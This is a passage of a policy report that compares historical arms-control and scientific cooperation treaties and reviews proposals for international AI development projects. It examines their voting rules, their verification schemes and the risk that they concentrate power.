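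| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | In force, with a major breach | Weapons the US had already renounced | No provision | No | In favour | Security Council veto on inquiries | Exchange of peaceful biology |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | No agreement | Some defence and company secrets | In dispute | No | Against | Majority vote for site investigations | In dispute |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | In force, with some cheating | Large arsenals | Mostly | No | In favour | Three quarters to stop a challenge inspection | Freer trade in chemicals |
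| CERN, 1953 | A leading laboratory | Money | No need | Yes | In favour, from outside | Mostly majority vote | Use of the machines |
| Euratom, 1957 | Inspections lasted; joint research faltered | Little in practice | Yes, at civil sites | No | Britain stayed out | Mixed | Contracts, which members fought over |
| ITER, 2006 | Under construction, very late | Money | No need | Yes | The US left and came back | Unanimity on the main questions | Site deal; divided manufacture |
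| Intelsat, 1964 | Worked for decades | Some American control | No need | No | In favour | Votes by quota | Return on capital |
| Urenco, 1970 | Still running, despite a theft | Separate commercial programmes | Poorly | Partly | The US was not a member | Unanimity | Royalties and profits |

### Giving up an advantage

The Baruch Plan fits the first explanation best. It was the only proposal that required a state to hand over a decisive military advantage, and it failed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, studied attempts to restrict weapons from ancient times to the present and reached a similar view. They think states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", and that military value matters most. Most of the successful bans they found were on weapons that were not particularly effective. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*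 (2023), a summary of their work by CNAS, the American think tank where Scharre works, presents the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons as the best illustration.

The failure of the 1948 proposal to share Antarctica is the hardest to explain by the value of what states would have given up. American officials saw little military or economic value in the land, yet most of the claimants refused to share it. Their refusal makes more sense if states object to giving up what they already hold, whatever it is worth. The claimants accepted the 1959 treaty, which let them keep their claims.

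Urenco fits that reading less well, because its partners pooled technology they already had. But they expected to make money from it, and Britain kept its weapons programme out of the arrangement.

The chemical weapons ban also required large sacrifices, because the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals to destroy. But both were giving up the same kind of weapon, and both still had nuclear weapons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which were among the most powerful weapons of their day. Scharre and Lamberth think states agreed to it mainly because they wanted to avoid a costly arms race. States can apparently make large sacrifices when their rivals make similar ones.

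Comparing CERN with Euratom helps test whether commercial value has the same effect as military value. Five of Euratom's six members also belonged to CERN, and they signed the two treaties within four years of each other. They built a physics laboratory together through CERN, but kept backing separate reactor industries after joining Euratom. The money to be made from reactors probably explains the difference, since the governments were largely the same and a general enthusiasm for European unity would have applied to both projects. However, two of those governments agreed to pool their centrifuges with Britain thirteen years after signing the Euratom treaty.

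### When inspection reveals too much

A state may be willing to disarm and still refuse the inspections that would prove it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a formal model of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Arming is wasteful, so two rivals should be able to find a settlement that gives each of them what an arms race would have given it, and then share the money they save. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail, because a state can show that it is not cheating by allowing inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that the inspections themselves are dangerous to the state being inspected.

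The model has two states, here called the monitor and the host, which bargain over something they both want. In each round the monitor either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The host chooses whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer and whether to arm in secret. The main assumptions are these:

- Each state acts as a single, calculating player. The only thing hidden from the monitor is whether the host is trying to arm.
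- An attempt to arm costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, everyone finds out at once.
- Admitting inspectors makes it likelier that the monitor will catch an attempt. It may also improve the monitor's prospects in a conflict.
- The monitor can reward restraint with a more generous settlement.

A deal without inspectors is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the host's temptation to cheat. G is what the host would gain by becoming armed, compared with what it would get after the deal collapsed. λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds in a given round, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ is the weight the host puts on the next round. On the left, S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, and the most the monitor can offer as a reward. The host loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, because success is visible, or if it fails and the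 monitor detects it, which happens with probability τ.

Inspectors raise τ, but they also add a second condition for a deal. The monitor could exploit what its inspectors have seen, and the host could throw them out and arm. If the payoffs from these two options add up to more than there is to divide, no settlement will satisfy both states. The host therefore has to be open enough for the monitor to catch cheating, but not so open that the monitor would rather attack. Sometimes no level of openness meets both requirements. If inspections revealed nothing useful in a conflict, the model implies that the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

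In a simplified example with invented numbers, two states, a monitor and a host, dispute 100 units of value. The example assumes a single round in which arming is free and always succeeds. An arms race would leave the monitor with 50 and the host with 30, and they would spend the other 20 on weapons. A host that armed undetected would end up with 70. If the monitor caught it, the arms race would follow and the host would get 30.

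1. **Spying from outside.** Satellites and agents catch cheating 20 per cent of the time. Cheating is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 to the host, so it will stay honest only if it gets at least 62. The monitor can get 50 from an arms race and will not leave the host more than 50. They cannot agree.
2. **Full inspections.** Inspectors catch cheating 70 per cent of the time, which lowers its value to 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 30 = 42. But they also find out where the host's air defences are, and the monitor could now win 75 by attacking. It will accept no less than 75, which leaves the host 25, and the host would do better in the arms race. Opening up has added 25 units to what the monitor can demand, in order to avoid a race that wastes only 20.
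3. **Shielded inspections.** A sensor identifies banned weapons and reveals nothing else about the site. It also catches cheating 70 per cent of the time, but the monitor could now win only 55 by attacking. The host needs at least 42 and can have up to 45. If it gets 43 and the monitor gets 57, both do better than in an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In one of them, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security service that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed its own people on earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

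Between the world wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or aircraft. Inspectors could have checked limits on those too, since the Allies had already supervised German disarmament on land. But British ministers opposed inspections, partly because they would reveal how poorly armed Britain was, or the "bareness of the cupboard".

The most persuasive evidence comes from the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, because the two sides and the weapons stayed the same. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials later decided they could not accept these themselves. In the second round, the United States proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor to detect whether missiles leaving the factory were of the banned type. Soviet leaders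 had concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals more than weaken the country. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987.

Among the cases here, the Antarctic Treaty fits the model best. In the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman cite Soviet acceptance of inspectors in Antarctica as evidence that neither ideology nor unfamiliarity was the reason Moscow refused them elsewhere. Zaidi and Dafoe apply the model to the Baruch Plan, which also fits, and find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviets seeing it as a threat to their existence.

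The difference between chemical and biological weapons also supports the theory. In 1984 the American defence secretary's office wanted a chemical weapons treaty to allow unimpeded inspections of every government facility. The Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected to opening secret sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. The final treaty's rules on managed access addressed much the same concern. Inspectors also had many physical things to check, including 97 production facilities that members declared, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

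*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain why biology is harder to control. It compares 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use them. States have agreed to limit almost none of the technologies that are in wide use and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination the paper calls the "dead zone". Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but few industries use it, so inspectors learn less about a country's unrelated activities.

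According to an article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, biotechnology fails both tests, but ordinary politics also contributed to the 2001 protocol's failure.

The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory worst. States signed it in 1972 with no provision for inspections, although cheating was easy to hide. The model can explain why the United States signed, since Washington thought a Soviet germ arsenal would change little. But in the model, a deal exists only if nobody arms, and the Soviet Union was expanding its programme as it signed, so by that definition the two superpowers never had a deal.

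The theory does not explain the 1948 refusals to share sovereignty in Antarctica either. Nobody had military secrets to protect there, and the claimants objected because they considered sovereignty indivisible. The theory also leaves out the order in which two armed rivals should disarm, which Washington and Moscow disagreed about in 1946. It has little bearing on CERN, Intelsat or ITER, which did not involve limiting arms.

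### Does it help to agree early?

States might find it easier to agree before anyone has a lead or an industry to protect. The ban on Antarctic mining fits this best, because no company had an oil field there to lose. CERN also fits, since no European country had an accelerator as large as the one CERN planned.

Antarctica's history is the strongest evidence against the idea that agreements are easier to reach early. The United States failed to get an agreement in 1948, when it faced fewer rivals, and succeeded in 1959, when Soviet scientists had several bases on the ice. The terms were better in 1959, and Chile's 1948 proposal suggests that similar terms might have worked earlier. But the United States was not yet ready to include the Soviet Union in 1948, so the eleven-year delay may have helped.

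The chemical weapons ban also came late, after decades of stockpiling. The American lead in satellites may even have helped Intelsat, since European governments had none of their own to fall back on.

The two weapons bans still support a narrower claim, that supporters of inspection have more bargaining power while the ban itself is being negotiated than afterward.

Governments can also deal with an uncertain future by agreeing for a limited time. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. Most agreements also allowed members to withdraw. Intelsat's interim terms, which let members leave on three months' notice, were fairly normal. Under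 them, the Americans and Europeans could start work while still disagreeing about who would be stronger in five years.

### What the leading state wants

Intelsat fits this explanation best, because the United States wanted a worldwide network and could not run one without other countries. The biological weapons protocol fits too, since American opposition ended the talks, at least for two decades.

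The leading state's support is not enough to make an agreement work. The clearest counterexample is the Antarctic plan of 1948, which the United States wrote but could not get most of the claimants to accept. That support may not always be necessary either. Urenco's partners went ahead without the United States, which had been enriching uranium for decades. Europe, Japan and Russia kept working on the ITER design after the United States left in 1998, although they signed the construction agreement only after it had returned.

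This explanation becomes circular if the only evidence that a state wanted a treaty is that it signed. Officials' writings from before the signing are better evidence, and they usually show several motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) argues that successful agreements have served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once. Its main example is the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences, which supporters could all back even though they disagreed about its purpose.

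The Antarctic Treaty appealed to groups with different aims. John Foster Dulles wanted to keep Soviet weapons out, scientists wanted access, and countries with territorial claims wanted to keep them. Atomic control also had broad support in 1946, but some of it was shallow. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Baruch and his team supported only a deal in which the United States made no substantial compromises, and gave up on control altogether when the Soviet Union refused. They still think winning over hard-headed officials like these is possible and may be essential.

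### Numbers and votes

Scharre and Lamberth expect agreement to be easier when it depends on fewer states. Urenco best fits that pattern because it succeeded with three governments, while the Baruch Plan fits it least because it depended mainly on two and still failed. In Antarctica, eight states failed to agree, but twelve later succeeded. The number of states probably matters less than whether the agreement includes those that could wreck it. Including the Soviet Union made the Antarctic talks larger, but it also removed the main outside threat to an agreement.

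Koremenos argues that powerful states ask for special rights, such as weighted votes or one-sided monitoring, when a project depends on their money or strength. Intelsat, which gave members votes in proportion to their investment, fits this closely. CERN does not, since its three largest contributors had only three of the twelve votes. They could accept this because contributions were capped and the laboratory had no commercial secrets.

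Giving every member a veto seems to make a treaty easier to sign but harder to run. In Antarctica, the consensus rule reassured Argentina and Chile in 1959 and later let China and Russia block limits on krill fishing. The need for unanimity also slowed reform at ITER, the fusion project, while CERN, the physics laboratory, used majority votes. That comparison is suggestive at best, because CERN's members were mostly on friendly terms and had a simpler machine to build.

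### What payments can and cannot buy

ITER fits the last explanation best. Side payments persuaded Japan to give up the site, and the promise of contracts helped keep other members in the project.

The Baruch Plan fits this pattern worst. It offered the Soviet Union a share in peaceful atomic energy, which could not substitute for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman's model may explain why offers like this fail. The monitor can compensate the host by any amount, but in the second version of the worked example, no division of the 100 units satisfies both sides. Compensation can settle a dispute over money, but it does little to address a state's fear that its rival will use the inspections against it.

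Payments should therefore work best in commercial projects, and most of the cases fit this pattern. Intelsat paid members a return on their capital, and Urenco's partners agreed on royalties for earlier inventions. Euratom is an exception, because its members could not divide reactor work in a way that suited all their industries. CERN managed without promising anybody a fixed share of the contracts.

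Rewards had mixed results in the arms treaties. Trade limits helped win over chemical companies, but the promise of peaceful exchange in biology led to a long quarrel.

### Explanations that these cases cannot separate

The two Antarctic cases are evidence against the idea that agreements worked because they were made early or among few countries. How much states had to give up and how dangerous inspection was to them explain the outcomes better, but nobody can tell which of the two caused the Baruch Plan to fail in 1946. A weapon that could decide a war is a lot to give up, and a state will also hide it, often close to its other secrets, so both explanations predict that the plan would fail. Stalin's determination to build a bomb might have been enough by itself to make it fail. CERN and Antarctica don't separate the two explanations either, because the military stakes were low and the members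 had little to hide.

The cases also differ in whether the parties were allies or rivals. Much of the evidence on voting and payments comes from Intelsat, Urenco, Euratom and CERN, which began entirely or mostly among allies or close partners. Most of the evidence on inspection comes from arms treaties, which rivals negotiated. ITER is the main exception to this pattern. A voting rule that works well at CERN might therefore do little for two states that fear each other.

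Hostility between countries does not by itself make an agreement fail. The Antarctic Treaty was signed in the middle of the Cold War, and another article in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods.

Even the 1987 missile treaty has a second explanation. Vaynman, one of the same scholars, argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that states are more likely to sign arms agreements when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure, and a treaty with strict inspections starts to seem worth the risk. In 1987 the Americans were trying to judge a new Soviet leadership, while Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's troubles at home. Better inspection methods and greater uncertainty may both have helped, but one treaty is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

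Political upheaval coincided with progress in some of these cases but not in others. The Soviet government let foreign experts into its biological sites in January 1991, during its last year in power. Roosevelt's death in 1945 also left Moscow dealing with an unfamiliar president, but no treaty followed.

Larger collections of treaties are less useful for explaining success and failure than their size suggests. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Koremenos's random sample contains only agreements that states concluded, so it cannot show why other negotiations collapsed. She finds that states fit the terms of a treaty to the problem they face. In her sample, 63 per cent of disarmament agreements involve an international organisation in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.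 If governments accept strict inspections mainly where inspections are safe, the success of inspected treaties does not prove that inspections made them succeed.

Vaynman and Volpe avoid part of this problem by starting from a list of technologies, including those that no treaty covers. But major treaties with formal checks are rare outside the nuclear field. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds two since the Second World War, the chemical weapons ban and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. That count leaves out the Antarctic Treaty, so the number of cases depends on what a researcher counts as arms control.

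Some of the recorded refusals may also be poor evidence of what the Soviet Union would have accepted in a sincere offer. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that the United States would not have considered safe for itself, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and take the blame.

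## What joint AI projects have been proposed, and how would they work?

People use the name "CERN for AI" for very different proposals. Some mean a European laboratory that would compete with American companies, while others mean the only place in the world where anyone may train the most capable models. A government could join the European laboratory by paying its share, but joining the worldwide one would require it to stop its own companies from training such models.

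The proposals differ most in what states would have to give up. Monopoly projects would shut down frontier work everywhere else. Allied projects would merge the efforts of friendly governments and their companies, and outsiders would lose ground over time. Catch-up projects would add a new developer and leave the existing ones alone.

### One permitted laboratory

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single, highly secure facility with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model when MAGIC was published, at about 20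 times that amount. The ban would therefore have stopped companies from training models like those they were already selling.

Cloud companies, which rent computers to most AI developers, would enforce the limit by refusing larger jobs. Later, the members would track AI chips and deny them to countries outside the agreement. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for better methods. It would share its early results, such as medical discoveries, with all members.

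Hausenloy and colleagues wanted a monopoly because a model might become dangerous during training, before anyone could test the finished version. A monopoly would also simplify inspection, as in the Baruch Plan, because any large training run outside the laboratory would be a violation.

A technical weakness of the proposal is that programmers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time in response, but this would bring more and more ordinary computing under the ban. They also set aside the question of whether states would accept the ban.

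### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill set out a more detailed monopoly plan in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note published by Forethought in January 2026. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. The plan borrows from the satellite organisation Intelsat, in which the United States initially held most of the votes.

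The plan has nine founding members. Five of them already share intelligence with one another: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan is just as essential, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries could buy shares, as could very large companies. The project would work like this:

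1. Members agree not to train models with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, unless the project approves. It would also check that the model could not automate much of AI research.
2. The project hires one or more existing AI companies and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.
3. Half of the computers are in the United States and half are in the other founding countries.
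4. The project encrypts the model weights and gives each founder a part.
5. Investors receive profits in proportion to what they put in.

Countries that stay outside the project but respect the limit would count as "in good standing" and get some equity, access to certain models and a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. All other non-members would lose AI-related trade with the members.

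The United States would share the cost, secure its supply of chips and keep most of the control. Its partners could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chip-making machines or start a rival project. Forethought admits that such threats look unlikely today. It expects them to become more credible if leaders come to believe that AI will soon improve itself very quickly, but thinks that change of mind is less likely than not.

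### Who could pass or block a decision?

Votes would be allocated according to equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half of it split equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages, but only countries could vote.

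Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six out of nine). These include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the values it should follow.

The United States could block any major decision, because the other shareholders together would hold at most 48 per cent. Any four founders could also block one, because only five would be left to support it. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes of 1.875 per cent, four of them, with 7.5 per cent in total, could stop a deployment that every other shareholder wanted.

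It is harder to work out how many votes the United States would need to pass a major decision, because the note leaves unclear which shares count. Some shares would be unsold at first, and companies might buy others. The note also does not settle whether the reserved 10 per cent comes with votes. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members would have none. The answer changes a great deal with the method of counting:

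| Shares that count | Total | Two thirds | Votes the US needs beyond its own 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7: all eight other founders, or fewer with help from other countries |
| Founders and buyers, if countries buy the whole 23 per cent | 90 | 60 | 8: any five other founders |
| Founders and countries in good standing, if companies buy the whole 23 per cent | 77 | 51.3 | None |
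| Founders only | 67 | 44.7 | None |

If all equity counts, the nine founders have 67 per cent of the votes, a third of a point more than the two thirds they need. If even one founder dissented, the United States would need votes from outside the group. If only the founders' shares count, the United States alone has more than two thirds of the votes, and the only limit on it is the requirement that six founders agree.

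The draft treaty at the end of the note omits that requirement. Read literally, the draft might let the United States amend the treaty alone until other countries had bought enough shares. Intelsat's 1964 agreement avoided this problem by requiring a fixed number of votes in addition to the American ones.

Poorer countries would have little say, however it is measured. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would get a seat on the board. India, which has about 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive roughly 0.9 per cent of the equity from the reserve if every country were in good standing.

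### Split weights and kill switches

Voting rights would not help the other founders if the American government seized the computers, so the plan adds two physical safeguards. One would require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could decrypt the model's weights, so the United States could not do it alone. But if the founders hold technically equal parts of the decryption key, six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without American consent, and the United States might well object to that.

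A computer also has to decrypt a model to run it, so splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than one in use. To protect the running model, the plan relies on kill switches in the data centres, which the leaders of all nine founding countries could access. The note does not specify whether one country could use them alone. If one country could, New Zealand could halt the whole project, and so could a spy who stole its codes. If all nine had to agree, the United States could block a shutdown of its own data centres, which is the case the switches are meant for. Letting any four or five founders act together would be a reasonable compromise.

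### Mergers among allies and companies

Belfield wants a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI companies. He doubts that CERN is a good model, since frontier AI has far more military value than particle physics. He prefers the model of the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost and received different levels of access. He acknowledges that the F-35 programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

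The partners would begin by ordering the next generation of AI chips in advance and using them to train one frontier model as a pilot. They would expand if the pilot went well. Chip makers would then sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private developers would have to join or work with older chips, although no law would forbid them from competing. Allies could use the finished model over the internet, or a licensed company in each country could run a copy under supervision.

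The allies would probably have no formal votes. Belfield expects the American government to consult them and then decide, because it would not accept being outvoted. They could still complain or leave, and they control resources that the Americans need, such as Dutch chip-making machines and Canadian electricity. He thinks a threat to build their own joint project would be only partly credible, since Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence.

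He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he does not claim that they settle the debate.

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes a broader merger that would start with a few companies and countries and ideally include everyone in the end. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, would have the members do four things roughly in order:

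1. Build chips and data centres that can withstand theft by a hostile state.
2. Work together on safety, with companies testing one another's models, and agree on how much risk is acceptable.
3. Pool computers, engineers and research secrets to build AI far more capable than people.
4. Spread the benefits around the world, partly through weaker versions of the models.

His plan starts with the kind of hardware that Intelsat for AGI would depend on. When he wrote, chips already had protected areas that were hard to steal from, but they were too small to hold a full-sized model.

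Brundage also suggests a way to start without anyone taking a large risk. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also sign promises that take effect only once enough others have signed. These steps would work well for computing power, which a company can take back if the others stop contributing, but less well for research secrets, which a company cannot make its rivals forget. He would therefore restrict who learns which methods, though he worries that too much secrecy inside the project would undermine trust in it.

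### Laboratories for countries that have fallen behind

Many European proposals have a different purpose. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that the EU create a laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would also be founding members. The first three years would cost €30–35 billion, including about €25 billion for data centres. Governments would have to keep paying after that, because AI chips last only about four years.

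Members would contribute money but would not have to give up any existing programme. A board of national politicians would choose the director and approve major releases, while the director would run the laboratory day to day. The weight of each country's vote would depend partly on how much it had invested, and big decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The plan leaves the exact threshold to later negotiations, so nobody can yet calculate which countries could block a decision. It includes a way to suspend or expel members, which ITER's founding agreement lacks.

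The laboratory would publish its early models openly, license later, more dangerous ones to trusted companies, and run the most capable ones itself. Sensitive work would stay at one secure site, while partners across Europe could share the rest.

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues argue that "bridge powers" should develop advanced AI together. These countries have substantial AI talent and computing power, but too little to reach the frontier alone. The memo argues that unless they cooperate, they must choose between depending on American or Chinese AI and falling behind. They could instead pool computers, researchers and specialist data, and guarantee one another access to the resulting models.

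Buying foreign models or using free ones would be much cheaper. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a foreign supplier can cut off service, and that security agencies may stop companies from releasing the most capable models. Those are good reasons for governments to want a secure supply, but they do not show that the bridge powers could build models good enough to provide it.

The memo's own figures suggest this would be hard. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, while the other G7 countries together had the equivalent of 79,000. The memo forecasts that a leading cluster of computers will cost about $21 billion by 2028, but other forecasts in its notes reach hundreds of billions. The memo also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and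 China. That count includes people who left for American laboratories long ago, so it overstates how many a new project could recruit. The partnership would still depend on American chips.

In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) propose a company rather than a research laboratory. They argue that publicly funded consortia have no clear product and cannot raise enough capital, so hardly anyone uses their models. The company would be modelled on Airbus, which European governments built from several national aircraft makers to compete with Boeing. Existing laboratories and firms, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, would train large models together. National companies would then adapt the models to local languages and sell them, much as national airlines fly the same aircraft.

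Governments would give up more under this plan than under the Brussels one, because a national champion would lose some of its independence. In that respect, the plan resembles Urenco. Tan and colleagues would start with two laboratories and about ten people working for three months, using about $150,000 of computing time. Such a small pilot could show whether the laboratories can work together, but would provide little evidence of whether they could build models as good as the best American ones.

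### Shares or inspectors instead of a joint laboratory

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, argues that governments do not need a joint project. AI companies could instead sell shares to investors worldwide, including foreign governments. The United States or another host country would promise not to nationalise the companies but would still regulate safety. Bostrom notes that this is close to the existing situation, so governments could start at once and rely on property law that courts already understand. He expects a new international organisation to take much longer to set up and to be less efficient.

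He also argues that a project owned by the American government would be less fair, because it would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's people, while anyone with enough money could buy shares in a company. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at about 0.9 for share ownership and 0.96 for a nationalised project in which every American has an equal stake.

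This comparison is less persuasive for control than for profits. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000 votes each, which the company might allocate to "key parties". If one share in a thousand were special, the special shares would carry just over half the votes. He stresses that the numbers are only illustrative and that both profits and votes should ideally be widely spread. But a company could easily welcome investors from everywhere and still leave control with a few founders. A host government could also break its promise once AI became decisive for national security, and Bostrom accepts that shares alone would not persuade a rival like China to give up its own programme.

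Some campaigners for AI safety would prefer an international inspectorate to a joint laboratory. They think the main things lacking are enforcement and political will, which more research would not supply. In their view, a European laboratory built to catch up with the leading companies would do little to change how those companies behave, and the companies are unlikely to agree to merge. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no developer may cross, and then to create a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

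Belfield, who supports both an inspectorate and a joint project, describes how an international agency could certify that a country properly regulates large training runs. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. He also relays an idea for detecting secret runs without revealing what a data centre is working on. An auditor would send a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer would suggest that the chip is busy with an unreported job.

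An inspectorate can enforce a rule only after states have agreed on one, and companies could still race one another up to the limit it sets. But it could work without a joint laboratory, and a monopoly project would need inspectors anyway to enforce its ban. If the aim is safety, that is a good reason to begin with the inspectorate, though it matters much less to a government mainly worried about losing access to American models.

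| Proposal | Who would take part | What states would give up | Frontier AI outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state, ideally led by the US and China | All large training runs at home | Banned |
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others buy shares | Large runs without approval; for the US, sole control of major decisions | Banned for members; trade penalties for others |
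| Belfield's allied partnership | The US, its allies and companies | Money and resources, with no formal votes for allies | Legal, but short of chips |
| Brundage's merged project | A few at first, ideally everyone | Computing power, then research secrets | Allowed at first |
| Petropoulos and colleagues' laboratory | European states and Canada | Money | Allowed |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Bridge powers | Money, data and computing time | Allowed |
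| Tan and colleagues' company | Middle powers' laboratories and firms | Some independence of national champions | Allowed |
| Bostrom's open investment | Anyone who buys shares | The host's freedom to nationalise | Depends on the version |

### Would one project concentrate too much power?

Supporters of a single leading project want it to be far enough ahead that it can slow down when safety requires. Competing companies find it hard to slow down, because any that pauses may fall behind. Brundage adds that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher each help only one developer now, which may not be the one with the most dangerous model.

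But whoever controlled the project might gain more power than any company or government has ever had. Forethought lists this among its main hesitations, and Brundage agrees that a badly designed merger could make the danger much worse. He would keep the computers together but share out control of them, for example by letting randomly chosen citizens make some decisions. Forethought expects democratic partners to insist on checks because each would fear domination by the others. Belfield points out that only four or five technology giants could work at the frontier in 2024, so power was already concentrated.

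The strength of these replies depends on the alternative. Intelsat for AGI offers a better safeguard than a purely American government project, because eight partners would have a say in major decisions, but it compares less well with several regulated companies that can check one another. Belfield's partnership offers weaker protection, because an ally that left in protest would take its money, but the United States would keep the finished model.

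Spreading the project's computers across more sites would make an American takeover harder but theft by foreign spies easier. Belfield would keep the computers in the United States under the protection of its security services, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a British member of the wartime atomic bomb project, spied for the Soviet Union. Intelsat for AGI would put half of them in other countries so that no single government could seize them all.

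### Would a joint project speed up AI?

A joint project with more money and chips could bring dangerous AI sooner. Forethought accepts this and thinks more control over the pace would be well worth an earlier arrival. Brundage also expects progress to speed up once companies pool their secrets, but only after the work on security and safety.

Their reply depends on the project using its lead to slow down. Its shareholders would want a return on a very large investment, and its members would face pressure to deliver. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI helps a little by requiring two thirds of the votes to adopt a policy on when to build more capable models. MAGIC goes further, since it would stop by default until it could prove its models safe.

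Catch-up projects are more open to the objection that they would speed up the race, because they would add a competitor without restraining the others. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible public project would attract scarce researchers and so push companies to behave better. That might happen, but companies could just as easily respond to a new rival by working faster.

### Could governments run one quickly enough?

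Brundage acknowledges that a joint project could become a huge and ineffective bureaucracy. He would leave to private companies whatever they do better, and he wants the founders to plan how to close the project if it fails. Forethought would hire existing AI companies to do the work. Petropoulos and colleagues would limit politicians to major strategic choices and require managers to get the board's permission before adding layers of hierarchy. Tan and colleagues reject permanent national quotas for contributions because governments would use them to favour their own firms.

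Hiring a company is probably the most convincing of these answers, since it would bring in a team that has already built frontier models. But it would also make the project dependent on that company. If only one or two firms could do the work, the members' representatives might struggle to challenge what the company's engineers told them.

Bostrom thinks that even good rules may be too slow if AI advances very fast, and that much will depend on the judgement of a few people in key positions. He says this is a problem for any system that relies on ordinary regulation, including his own. He suggests that an AI company and its government might have to work together unusually closely, which would weaken the independence that investors are counting on under his proposal.

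### What about China?

Hausenloy and colleagues hoped that the United States and China would lead their project together. Belfield thinks joint work with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because of the risk of theft. Brundage would bring China in once the project was secure, and Forethought would invite China to buy shares.

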